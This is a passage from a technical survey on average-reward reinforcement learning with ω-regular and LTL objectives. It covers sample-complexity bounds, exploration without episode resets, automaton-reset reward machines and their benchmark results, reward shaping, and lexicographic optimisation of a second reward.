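Recent work on average rewards in general measures difficulty differently, using the bias span H, the difference between the highest and lowest relative values of states under an optimal policy. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) shows that, with a generative model and rewards between 0 and 1, about |S||A|H/ε² samples are enough for weakly communicating MDPs. For multichain MDPs, about |S||A|(B + H)/ε² are enough, where B is the transient time, the longest expected time that any positional policy takes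 to reach a recurrent class. Both bounds are optimal up to logarithmic factors.

The building with the loose landing shows why B is needed. If each step before a fall earns reward 1, the optimal policy moves to the sound balcony and never misses a reward, so H is 0 for every p. A policy that stays on the landing takes 1/p steps on average to fall, so B is at least 1/p.

The general reward machine can make B larger than it is in the environment, because it permanently records every new transition. If an action has a harmless outcome with probability p, a policy that keeps repeating the action remains in transient product states for about 1/p steps, until that outcome occurs. Both B and H depend on P, so these bounds describe how hard a product is to learn, but a user who does not know P cannot use them to decide when to stop.

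The 2026 results for learning from a single stream of experience do not apply to multichain products. The reset construction makes the product communicating, so only H matters, but the penalty c raises H. If the robot can earn 1 per step forever after a correct commitment, a dead automaton state is worth at least |c| less than a committed one, because the robot incurs the penalty when it resets. Rescaling the rewards to [0, 1] also shrinks the permitted error by a factor of |c| + 1. Together, these effects make the bound roughly |S||A|(|c| + 1)²/ε², which is about 10,000|S||A|/ε² for a penalty of 100. In the earlier example with calls from the office, making the calls ten times rarer raised the required penalty about tenfold, which makes this bound about 100 times larger.

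## Exploration without episode resets and the experimental record

Sample bounds give the amount of data a learner needs, but in a single unbroken run the learner must also reach the states where it can collect useful data. Resetting the automaton ensures that it can always reach them. How long this takes depends on how the learner explores, and most of the evidence on this comes from ten small benchmarks.

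### Before the first reward

If only accepting transitions earn a reward, the rewards give a learner no basis for choosing between actions until it happens to take such a transition. Suppose the charger is at the end of a passage with 20 doors. Each door has two buttons, one that opens it and one that sends the robot back to the start. A robot that presses buttons at random needs an average of 2²¹ − 2 steps (about 2.1 million) to reach the charger for the first time.

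With the reset method, the penalty c is the only nonzero reward the learner receives during this time. The learner therefore learns to avoid resets, and possibly also the commitments that lead to them, before it learns how they can be useful.

*PlatoLTL* (2026) calls efficient exploration a key challenge for LTL objectives because their rewards are typically sparse. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, measured the effect of sparse rewards on a 10 × 10 grid where a robot had to visit three places in order. With extra rewards for each completed stage, their learner satisfied the objective 99.8% of the time after 75 training episodes. Without them, the rate was 5.7% after 75 episodes, and the learner needed 175 to converge. The learner used discounted rewards and returned to the start after each episode, so the same task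 could be harder in a single run without resets.

### Exploration that breaks persistence

The earlier environment has one state labelled a and one without that label, and the robot can stay or move at each step. For FG a, the best policy goes to a, commits and stays there, which gives an average of 1. If the learner follows this policy but acts at random in one step out of ten, and half of these random actions take it out of a, it leaves a with probability δ = 0.05 at each step.

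Without automaton resets, the first departure after committing ends all reward. That departure happens after 20 steps on average, so nearly all the data in a run of 10 million steps come from a dead automaton state.

With resets, the learner can recover, but each departure incurs the penalty c and takes three steps without positive reward: the reset, the return and the new commitment. Ignoring random actions during these three steps, the learner earns an average of

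(1/δ + c) / (1/δ + 3).

This average is 0.83 for c = −1 and −5.7 for c = −150. Without the random actions, the policy's average is still 1 in both cases. Never committing gives 0, so a learner that judged policies by the rewards it actually received would not commit whenever the penalty exceeded 20.

Differential Q-learning avoids this mistake because its updates use the highest estimate in the next state, whatever action the learner takes there. Under the conditions of its convergence theorem, its estimate of the gain tends to 1, but early estimates can be far off. For one benchmark, Kazemi and colleagues used c = −150 with step sizes α = 0.2 and η = 0.1. If all estimates start at 0, a single reset lowers the estimated gain to −3. After that, even a step with reward 0 produces an error of +3, so the learner raises its estimate for whatever action it takes next.

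A learner that keeps trying every action still violates FG a in its own run, so it eventually has to stop exploring and follow the policy it has learned.

Recurrence objectives do not have this conflict. In a communicating environment, a robot that gives every action a fixed positive probability visits the charger infinitely often with probability 1, even if it learns nothing.

### Two hundred settings without episode resets

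Kazemi and colleagues tested their reset method, including hard resets, on ten communicating environments with absolute liveness objectives. The environments have 4 to 2,592 states, and their products have 29 to 15,426.

They compared it with two methods that use discounted Q-learning. One was random termination. The other, which Bozkurt and colleagues published in 2020, uses one discount factor for accepting states and another, closer to 1, for the rest.

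In the continuing test, no method could return the environment to its initial state. Kazemi and colleagues drew 200 random combinations of settings for each method and benchmark and trained each combination for 10 million steps. They did this instead of tuning the baselines, which might have had no working settings. The exploration rate ranged from 0.01 to 1, the penalty size from 1 to 200 and ζ from 0.5 to 0.995, all on a logarithmic scale. They chose the ranges and the training length by finding values that worked when episodes could restart.

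On many benchmarks, every policy the baselines learned had satisfaction probability 0, regardless of setting. The reset method had at least one setting that gave probability 1 on every benchmark.

This confirms that non-communicating products cause failures in practice as well as in theory. It is weaker evidence that the reset method is reliable, because the method meets this standard if just one of the 200 sampled settings works. If only 1% of settings worked, a sample of 200 would still include a working one 87% of the time. The benchmark "adverse" may be a case where few settings work. Kazemi and colleagues later chose a penalty of 150 for it by hand, and if it needs a penalty at least that large, only about 11 of the 200 sampled settings would have had one.

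The test also does not separate the effect of averaging from the effect of resetting the automaton, because only the average-reward learner could restart its automaton. Random termination adds another trap, since with ζ = 0.995 a run reaches the sink after 200 accepting transitions on average. A discounted learner with the same reset action would have been a useful third baseline. Without it, the results support automaton resets more clearly than they support average rewards.

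### Hand-tuned settings

In a second comparison, Kazemi and colleagues let the baselines restart episodes, while the reset method still had to learn in a single run. They tuned all settings by hand to minimize training time. They then verified that the learned policies were optimal with a model checker, a program that computes satisfaction probabilities exactly. The table gives training times in seconds, averaged over five runs. The last two columns refer to the reset method.

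| Benchmark | Environment states | Product states | Reset method | Random termination | Two discount factors | c | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 202 | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 | −150 | 10 million |
| frozenSmall | 16 | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 | −1 | 500,000 |
| frozenLarge | 64 | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 | −1 | 3 million |
| windy | 123 | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 | −1 | 1 million |
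| windyStoch | 130 | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 | −1 | 2 million |
| grid5x5 | 25 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 | −1 | 200,000 |
| ishift | 4 | 29 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −1 | 10,000 |
| doublegrid | 1,296 | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 | −2 | 12 million |
| busyRingMC2 | 72 | 288 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −1 | 10,000 |
| busyRingMC4 | 2,592 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 | −1 | 1.5 million |

The reset method was the fastest on three benchmarks, tied on one and slower than at least one baseline on the other six. Its largest advantage was on frozenSmall, where it was ten times as fast as the better baseline. But it was the slowest of the three methods on the two largest products, taking about five times as long as the best baseline on doublegrid and 2.6 times as long on busyRingMC4. Kazemi and colleagues call their method competitive, which is fair given that its agent had to recover from its own mistakes.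 Two benchmarks are too few to establish a trend with size, but these results give no reason to expect the method to scale better than the baselines.

For a physical robot, the number of steps matters more than computing time. At one step per second, the 12 million steps for doublegrid would take 139 days. The comparison omits the baselines' step counts, so it does not show which method needs the fewest steps.

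A penalty of 1 was enough on eight benchmarks and a penalty of 2 on doublegrid, but adverse used 150. Environment size does not explain the difference, since adverse has 202 states and the largest environment, with 2,592, used a penalty of 1. The best exploration rate also varied, from 0.1 on most benchmarks to 0.95 on windy, where the learner acted almost entirely at random during training. This tuning relied on the model checker, which needs the transition probabilities. A designer who does not know them would have to judge each setting by the robot's behaviour.

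The choice of objectives suits the method, because a safety requirement such as "never enter the stairwell" is not an absolute liveness objective. In a communicating environment, acting at random already satisfies any objective that demands only recurrence, so a satisfaction probability of 1 is more informative for objectives that include persistence.

### Extra rewards that leave the average unchanged

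Reward shaping can remedy sparse rewards by adding rewards for progress. However, a poorly chosen bonus can change which policy is best. For example, a robot that earns a bonus for each step towards the charger may walk back and forth forever. To prevent this, the designer can choose a bounded function Φ of the product state and make each bonus the change in Φ. Over t steps, the bonuses add up to the last value of Φ minus the first. This difference is bounded, so its contribution to the average tends to 0 for every policy.

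Suppose a robot has to visit a charger and then a mailbox, over and over, and earns a reward of 1 at the mailbox, where each round ends. If Φ is 1/2 while the mailbox is due and 0 while the charger is due, the robot earns 1/2 at each place instead. The total per round is still 1, but the first reward comes sooner.

Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) introduced the first shaping framework for average rewards in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*. They derive Φ from a safety formula, such as "always stay in the kitchen" for a robot, and let it depend on the action as well as the state. Φ is higher for actions from which the robot cannot violate the formula than for all others. To find these actions, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible. The formula is only advice, because the robot's objective is an ordinary reward, for example for finding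 rubbish, and the best policy may violate the formula.

Jiang and colleagues tested shaping with a neural network on a simulated cleaning robot. They compared it with learning without advice and with shielding, which forbids any action that goes against the advice. When all the rubbish was in the kitchen, shielding did best from the start and shaping soon caught up. When some of it was in the corridor, the shielded robot never discovered it, while the shaped robot learned to sweep there too.

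In another task, rubbish appeared only near a person the robot had to keep in sight. Neither shaping nor learning without advice reached the optimal average, because the robot kept choosing some actions at random and could lose sight of the person. The same kind of loss occurs in the FG a example.

### Exploration guided by the automaton

More recent methods derive the extra rewards from the objective's automaton. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) gives every automaton state a value by assuming, at first, that the robot moves to each neighbouring automaton state with equal probability. This assumption is usually too optimistic, but it gives states closer to acceptance higher values before the robot has reached acceptance. The learner earns a bonus when this value rises, and it corrects the assumed probabilities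 as it observes real transitions.

Bagatella and colleagues' method for directed exploration with ω-regular objectives learned faster than its competitors on grids with long corridors or many stages. It also worked with neural networks on simulated robots, including one that learned to do front flips indefinitely, although the robot results were noisier. However, the method discounts rewards at accepting states, and the grid experiments restart episodes.

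Hau and Abate instead have the learner keep a probability distribution over possible environments and plan ahead with it, so it can weigh the value of gathering more information. On a task of visiting two places infinitely often, their learner completed 4.5 rounds per test run, compared with 3.9 for a model-free method, and converged after 300 episodes instead of 400. When they removed the automaton state from the planning step, it completed 0.08 rounds per run. The number of rounds measures how often the learner makes progress, not its probability of satisfying the objective.

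### Neural networks in one unbroken run

Differential Q-learning keeps a table with a separate estimate for every action in every product state, which is impossible if the state consists of camera images or joint angles. A neural network can replace the table because it generalises between similar states.

Average rewards have an advantage here in principle, because their values leave out a large term that the discounted values of all states share. This term is about g/(1 − γ), where g is the gain and γ is the discount factor. For g = 1 and γ = 0.9999, it is 10,000, while the difference between a good and a bad action may be less than 1. Kazemi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a network may be unable to represent such small differences.

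The theory of learning with average rewards is less developed than the theory for discounted rewards. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) notes that with average rewards, even the standard update for evaluating a fixed policy is not a contraction in any norm. In *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, Lee and Ryu (2025) proved the first sample bounds for learning from existing data with function approximation in weakly communicating MDPs, and extended them to data from a single run. This class of MDPs includes any product that the reset construction has made communicating.

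Deep average-reward algorithms also exist, such as *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), a variant of the algorithm that Bagatella and colleagues used for their simulated robots. But apparently no one has published a test of such an algorithm on an ω-regular objective, and Kazemi and colleagues leave function approximation to future work.

Results on ordinary rewards suggest that the lack of resets would be a serious obstacle. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested four well-known discounted algorithms on five simulated robots that were never reset to their starting positions, then repeated the tests with rare random resets. On a swimming robot, the resets increased one algorithm's advantage over random behaviour by 1,384%.

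Without resets, a robot that had to stand up stayed in a small set of poor positions for long periods, although it was physically able to leave them. The swimming robot kept encountering values it had never seen, because one of its angles could grow without limit. Automaton resets help with neither problem because they don't change the robot's physical state.

Wan and colleagues also let the learner choose when to reset the environment, with a penalty for each reset. In some of these tasks, the algorithms did little better than random behaviour, or even worse. In tasks with fixed rules for resets, a higher penalty sometimes increased the total reward, so they recommend tuning the penalty as well as treating it as part of the problem.

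## Maximising a separate average reward among satisfying policies

An ω-regular objective often leaves many policies to choose from. A robot that has to visit its charger infinitely often can use a lot of energy on the way or very little, and the rewards discussed so far do not distinguish between these policies. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a second reward unrelated to the objective, such as minus the energy used at each step. The robot should maximise the probability of satisfying the objective and, among the policies that achieve this maximum, maximise the average of the second reward, which makes the ordering of the two criteria lexicographic.

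### Why a weighted sum does not express the priority

Kazemi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the earlier two-state environment, where only one state is labelled a. Staying in the state not labelled a earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. The objective is GF a.

The obvious approach is to add a reward of w for each accepting transition, which here means each step that starts in a. The averages are then

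- 1 for never visiting a;
- w for staying in a forever;
- (k + w)/(k + 2) for visiting a after every k rewarded steps.

The last of these is always below the larger of the other two. The learner never visits a if w is below 1, which violates the objective, and it stays in a if w is above 1, so it never earns the second reward. A robot that visits a after every 100 rewarded steps satisfies GF a and has an average second reward of 100/102, or about 0.98, but no weight makes this policy optimal.

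The reward machine of Le and colleagues does not solve the problem either. Its fixed action outside a is to move to a, so the robot would lose all reward for the objective if it stayed outside a to earn the second reward.

In environments with irreversible choices, a weighted sum also fails for the simpler reason that the designer does not know how large the weight must be. Suppose one action satisfies the objective with probability 1 and then earns nothing, while another satisfies it with probability 1 − p and earns 1 per step. Even with a reward whose average equals the satisfaction probability, the learner prefers the first action only if the weight on that reward exceeds 1/p, and p is unknown.

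### Visits that cost nothing on average

Visiting a takes two steps without reward, one to get there and one to return, so a policy that visits a after every k rewarded steps averages k/(k + 2). To get within ε of 1, it needs k ≥ 2/ε − 2, so ε = 0.01 requires k ≥ 198. No finite-memory policy that satisfies GF a with probability 1 can reach an average of 1, because it must visit a with some positive frequency f and so averages at most 1 − f.

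A policy with unbounded memory can reach an average reward of 1 by increasing k by one in each round. After n rounds, it has taken n(n + 1)/2 rewarded steps and 2n others, so its average is (n + 1)/(n + 5), which tends to 1. The average is about 0.96 after 100 rounds and 0.996 after 1,000.

The visits to a become so rare that their long-run frequency is 0, and events of frequency 0 do not affect an average. The visits therefore do not lower the average of the second reward, but without them the robot would violate GF a.

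The priority can still be expensive for other objectives. With FG a, every satisfying policy averages 0 in this environment.

The example also shows a limit on what any reward machine can achieve. A positional policy on a finite product has finite memory, so it cannot be exactly optimal here. A learning algorithm that returns positional policies can at best get within a chosen ε of the optimum.

### A reward machine with two layers

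Kazemi and colleagues achieve this for absolute liveness objectives in communicating environments. They combine the environment with a good-for-MDPs automaton and add one bit b, which starts at 0. The learner's reward depends on b as follows:

- While b is 0, the learner receives the second reward unchanged. At each step, b switches to 1 with probability β.
- While b is 1, the learner receives the second reward plus a negative number c₁. An accepting transition switches b back to 0.

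The number c₁ is so low that even the best reward with b = 1 is below the worst reward with b = 0. The learner therefore has an incentive to find an accepting transition whenever the bit switches. It generates the random switches itself, so it does not need to know the environment's probabilities.

The machine has two resets to keep the product communicating. The automaton reset described earlier leaves b unchanged, and the second reset changes b from 1 to 0. Both give a penalty c₂.

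In the two-state example, let β = 0.05 and c₁ = −2. The robot stays outside a for an average of 20 steps, earning 1 per step, before b switches to 1. It then moves to a and back in two steps, each with a reward of −2, and the step out of a switches b back to 0. The second reward averages 20/22, or 0.91. The random switch serves the same purpose as the counter k, with an average of 1/β rewarded steps per round.

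The average that the learner maximises includes c₁ and is 16/22, or 0.73. If the learner instead used the second reset whenever b switched to 1, it would never visit a, and its average would be (20 + c₂)/21. With c₂ = −1 this is 0.90, so the learner would choose the reset and violate the objective. The penalty c₂ must be below about −4.7 to prevent this.

### Choosing β before the reset penalty

The designer can set c₁ first, since it depends only on the range of the second reward. If that reward lies between 0 and 1, any c₁ below −1 works.

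β must then be small enough that detours to accepting transitions hardly affect the average. With c₁ = −10 and β = 0.5, for example, the learner in the two-state environment would stay in a forever, because each switch of the bit would then cause one penalised step instead of two, and avoiding the extra penalty would outweigh losing the second reward. With β = 0.05, it would instead stay outside a and visit when the bit switches.

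The penalty c₂ is chosen last, because the value needed to deter resets depends on β. Let v\* be the supremum of the average second reward over policies that maximise the satisfaction probability. By Theorem 5.3, for every ε > 0 there is a threshold β\* > 0 such that every β below β\* has its own threshold c\* < 0. If c₂ is below c\*, every positional policy that maximises the average reward on the product also maximises the satisfaction probability and has an average second reward of at least v\* − ε.

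The proof uses the fact that the best satisfaction probability in a communicating environment is 0 or 1. If it is 1 and c₂ is low enough, an optimal policy resets only finitely many times. After that, only accepting transitions can switch b back to 0, so a run on which this happens infinitely often satisfies the objective. A policy could instead stay at b = 1 forever, but a satisfying policy has a higher average when β is small. If the best satisfaction probability is 0 and c₂ is low enough, the learner eventually stays at b = 1 and receives c₁ at every step. This constant does not change the ranking of policies, so the learner still maximises the second reward.

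The published proof gives a formula for c\* that depends only on β and the rewards. The formula assumes that a policy that resets forever does so every time b switches to 1, but a policy can reset far less often, for example only when the automaton has committed to staying in the office and a rare call makes the robot leave. The threshold c\* still exists, but it depends on the unknown transition probabilities, as it does for the machine with a single objective. The threshold β\* also depends on them, because they affect how long the robot needs to find an accepting transition and return.

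### Shrinking β during the run

Theorem 5.4 shows how to turn the learned policy into an exactly optimal one with unbounded memory. The robot keeps the policy's decisions for b = 0 and b = 1 but replaces the fixed β with a probability β(i) at step i, where β(i) tends to 0. The detours become increasingly rare, and the average second reward tends to v\*.

As stated, the theorem requires only that β(i) tend to 0, which is not enough. If β(i) = 1/(i + 1)², the probability that the bit never switches is

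(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2.

In the two-state example, a robot that starts outside a would then have a one in two chance of never visiting a. On the remaining runs, the bit switches only finitely often with probability 1, so the robot violates GF a there too. The probabilities β(i) must also sum to infinity, as they do for β(i) = 1/(i + 1). With this choice, the bit switches about 13 times in the first million steps and, with probability 1, infinitely often.

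### Seven small case studies

Kazemi and colleagues tested the two-layer machine with differential Q-learning on seven environments, again without resetting the environment. By default, they used β = 0.05, an exploration rate of 0.1 and a single run of one million steps, and they tuned all settings by hand. Times and average rewards are means over five runs.

| Case study | Environment states | Product states | Time in seconds | Satisfaction probability | Average second reward | Best possible | Penalty size |
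|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infmem | 2 | 8 | 0.758 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 100 |
| vessels | 24 | 576 | 1.115 | 1 | −0.100 | 0 | 50 |
| grid4x4c4 | 16 | 512 | 1.959 | 1 | 0.004 | 0 | 50 |
| grid4x4c2 | 16 | 256 | 1.930 | 1 | 0.002 | 0 | 50 |
| grid5x5c4 | 25 | 800 | 1.977 | 1 | −0.001 | 0 | 60 |
| grid5x5c2 | 25 | 400 | 1.872 | 1 | −0.001 | 0 | 60 |
| grid4x7 | 28 | 896 | 1.741 | 1 | 0.000 | 0 | 100 |

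The learned policies satisfied the objective with probability 1 in every case, and their average second reward was within 0.004 of the optimum on all but vessels. Two of the averages are slightly above the best possible value, so the column must contain estimates.

The result for infmem, the two-state example, does not fit the stated settings. With β = 0.05, a satisfying policy can average only about 0.91, as calculated above. An average of 0.999 would require β to be about 0.0005 or to shrink during the run, and the article does not explain the difference. The experiments include no other method for comparison, and the largest environment has 28 states, so they show that the construction can work but provide little evidence of how it scales.

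### Planning when the model is known

A designer who knows the transition probabilities needs neither β nor the penalties. *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) combines a parity objective with a mean-payoff threshold, which requires a run to have an average reward of at least ν. Each state has a whole number as its priority, and a run satisfies the parity objective if the smallest priority it visits infinitely often is even. Every ω-regular objective can be expressed as a parity objective on a suitable product.

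For each even priority, their algorithm finds the maximal end components in which that priority is the smallest and keeps those where the best average is at least ν. Inside such a component, a policy can meet both conditions with probability 1 by alternating between two positional policies, one that maximises the average and one that leads to a state with the smallest priority. The algorithm then maximises the probability of reaching one of these components. The whole computation takes polynomial time.

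Guaranteeing an average of at least ν can require infinite memory, as in the two-state example with ν = 1, while finite memory is enough to guarantee an average strictly above ν.

Maximising the probability of both satisfying the objective and averaging at least ν can favour a different policy from lexicographic optimisation, which puts the objective first. Suppose one route satisfies the objective with probability 1 and averages 0, and another satisfies it with probability 0.9 and averages 1 whenever it succeeds. For ν = 1, the second route is more likely to meet both conditions, but a lexicographic learner must take the first.

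An acceptable long-run average also does not guarantee that a robot's battery never runs out. Chatterjee and Doyen give an example in which the long-run average energy balance is acceptable with probability 1, but the battery has a positive probability of running out whatever its initial charge. They therefore also study energy objectives, which require the charge never to fall below 0. *Finite-memory Strategies for Almost-sure Energy-MeanPayoff Objectives in MDPs* (Dantam and Mayr, 2024) shows that finite memory is enough to keep the charge non-negative while achieving a strictly positive average of a second quantity, although the memory may have to be exponentially large. If a parity objective replaces the second average, infinite memory can be necessary.

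Ding and colleagues (2014) minimise the average cost per cycle, where a cycle ends each time the robot completes a recurring task such as a delivery. Their objectives have the form GF φ ∧ ψ, where φ marks the end of a cycle. Kazemi and colleagues describe the policy-iteration algorithm of Ding and colleagues as applying to communicating MDPs. Minimising the average cost per step instead can favour delay. If waiting is free and each delivery costs 5, a robot can push its cost per step towards 0 by delivering ever more rarely, but its cost per cycle remains 5.

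Atia and colleagues (2021) use a linear program to maximise average reward in a known multichain MDP subject to steady-state constraints, which bound the share of time spent in certain states. In the two-state example, requiring at least 10% of the time to be spent in state a limits the average reward to 0.9, whereas GF a permits averages arbitrarily close to 1. Steady-state constraints are therefore better when certain states must be visited frequently.

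Voloshin and colleagues minimise cost among the policies that maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. Under the conditions described earlier, they learn from samples rather than assuming known transition probabilities.

### Learning with a known transition graph

*Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) studies how to maximise the average reward while satisfying a parity objective, either with probability 1 or, in a stricter version, on every possible run. The learner is not given the rewards or the transition probabilities, but it is given the set of possible transitions and a lower bound on their probabilities. This paper predates the closely related work of Kazemi and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first on lexicographic ω-regular and average-reward objectives in reinforcement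 learning.

In an end component whose smallest priority is even, the learner first explores long enough to estimate the probabilities and rewards, then computes a policy with the best estimated average reward. It then alternates between following this policy for a long, fixed number of steps and exploring for as many steps as there are states. Each exploration phase has a positive chance of reaching the smallest priority, so the learner satisfies the objective with probability 1. For any chosen ε and γ, its average reward is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − γ. The learner needs only finite memory to do this. With infinite memory, it can keep improving its estimates forever and attain the best average with probability 1.

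Continued learning can conflict with the objective. Křetínský and colleagues give an example with two regions in which the robot can satisfy the objective, connected only through a state with a smaller, odd priority. The robot must eventually stop passing through that state, so it has to settle in one region after finitely many comparisons and may choose the worse one. In that environment, no learner, however much memory it has, can guarantee either a nearly optimal average with probability 1 or an exactly optimal average with high probability.
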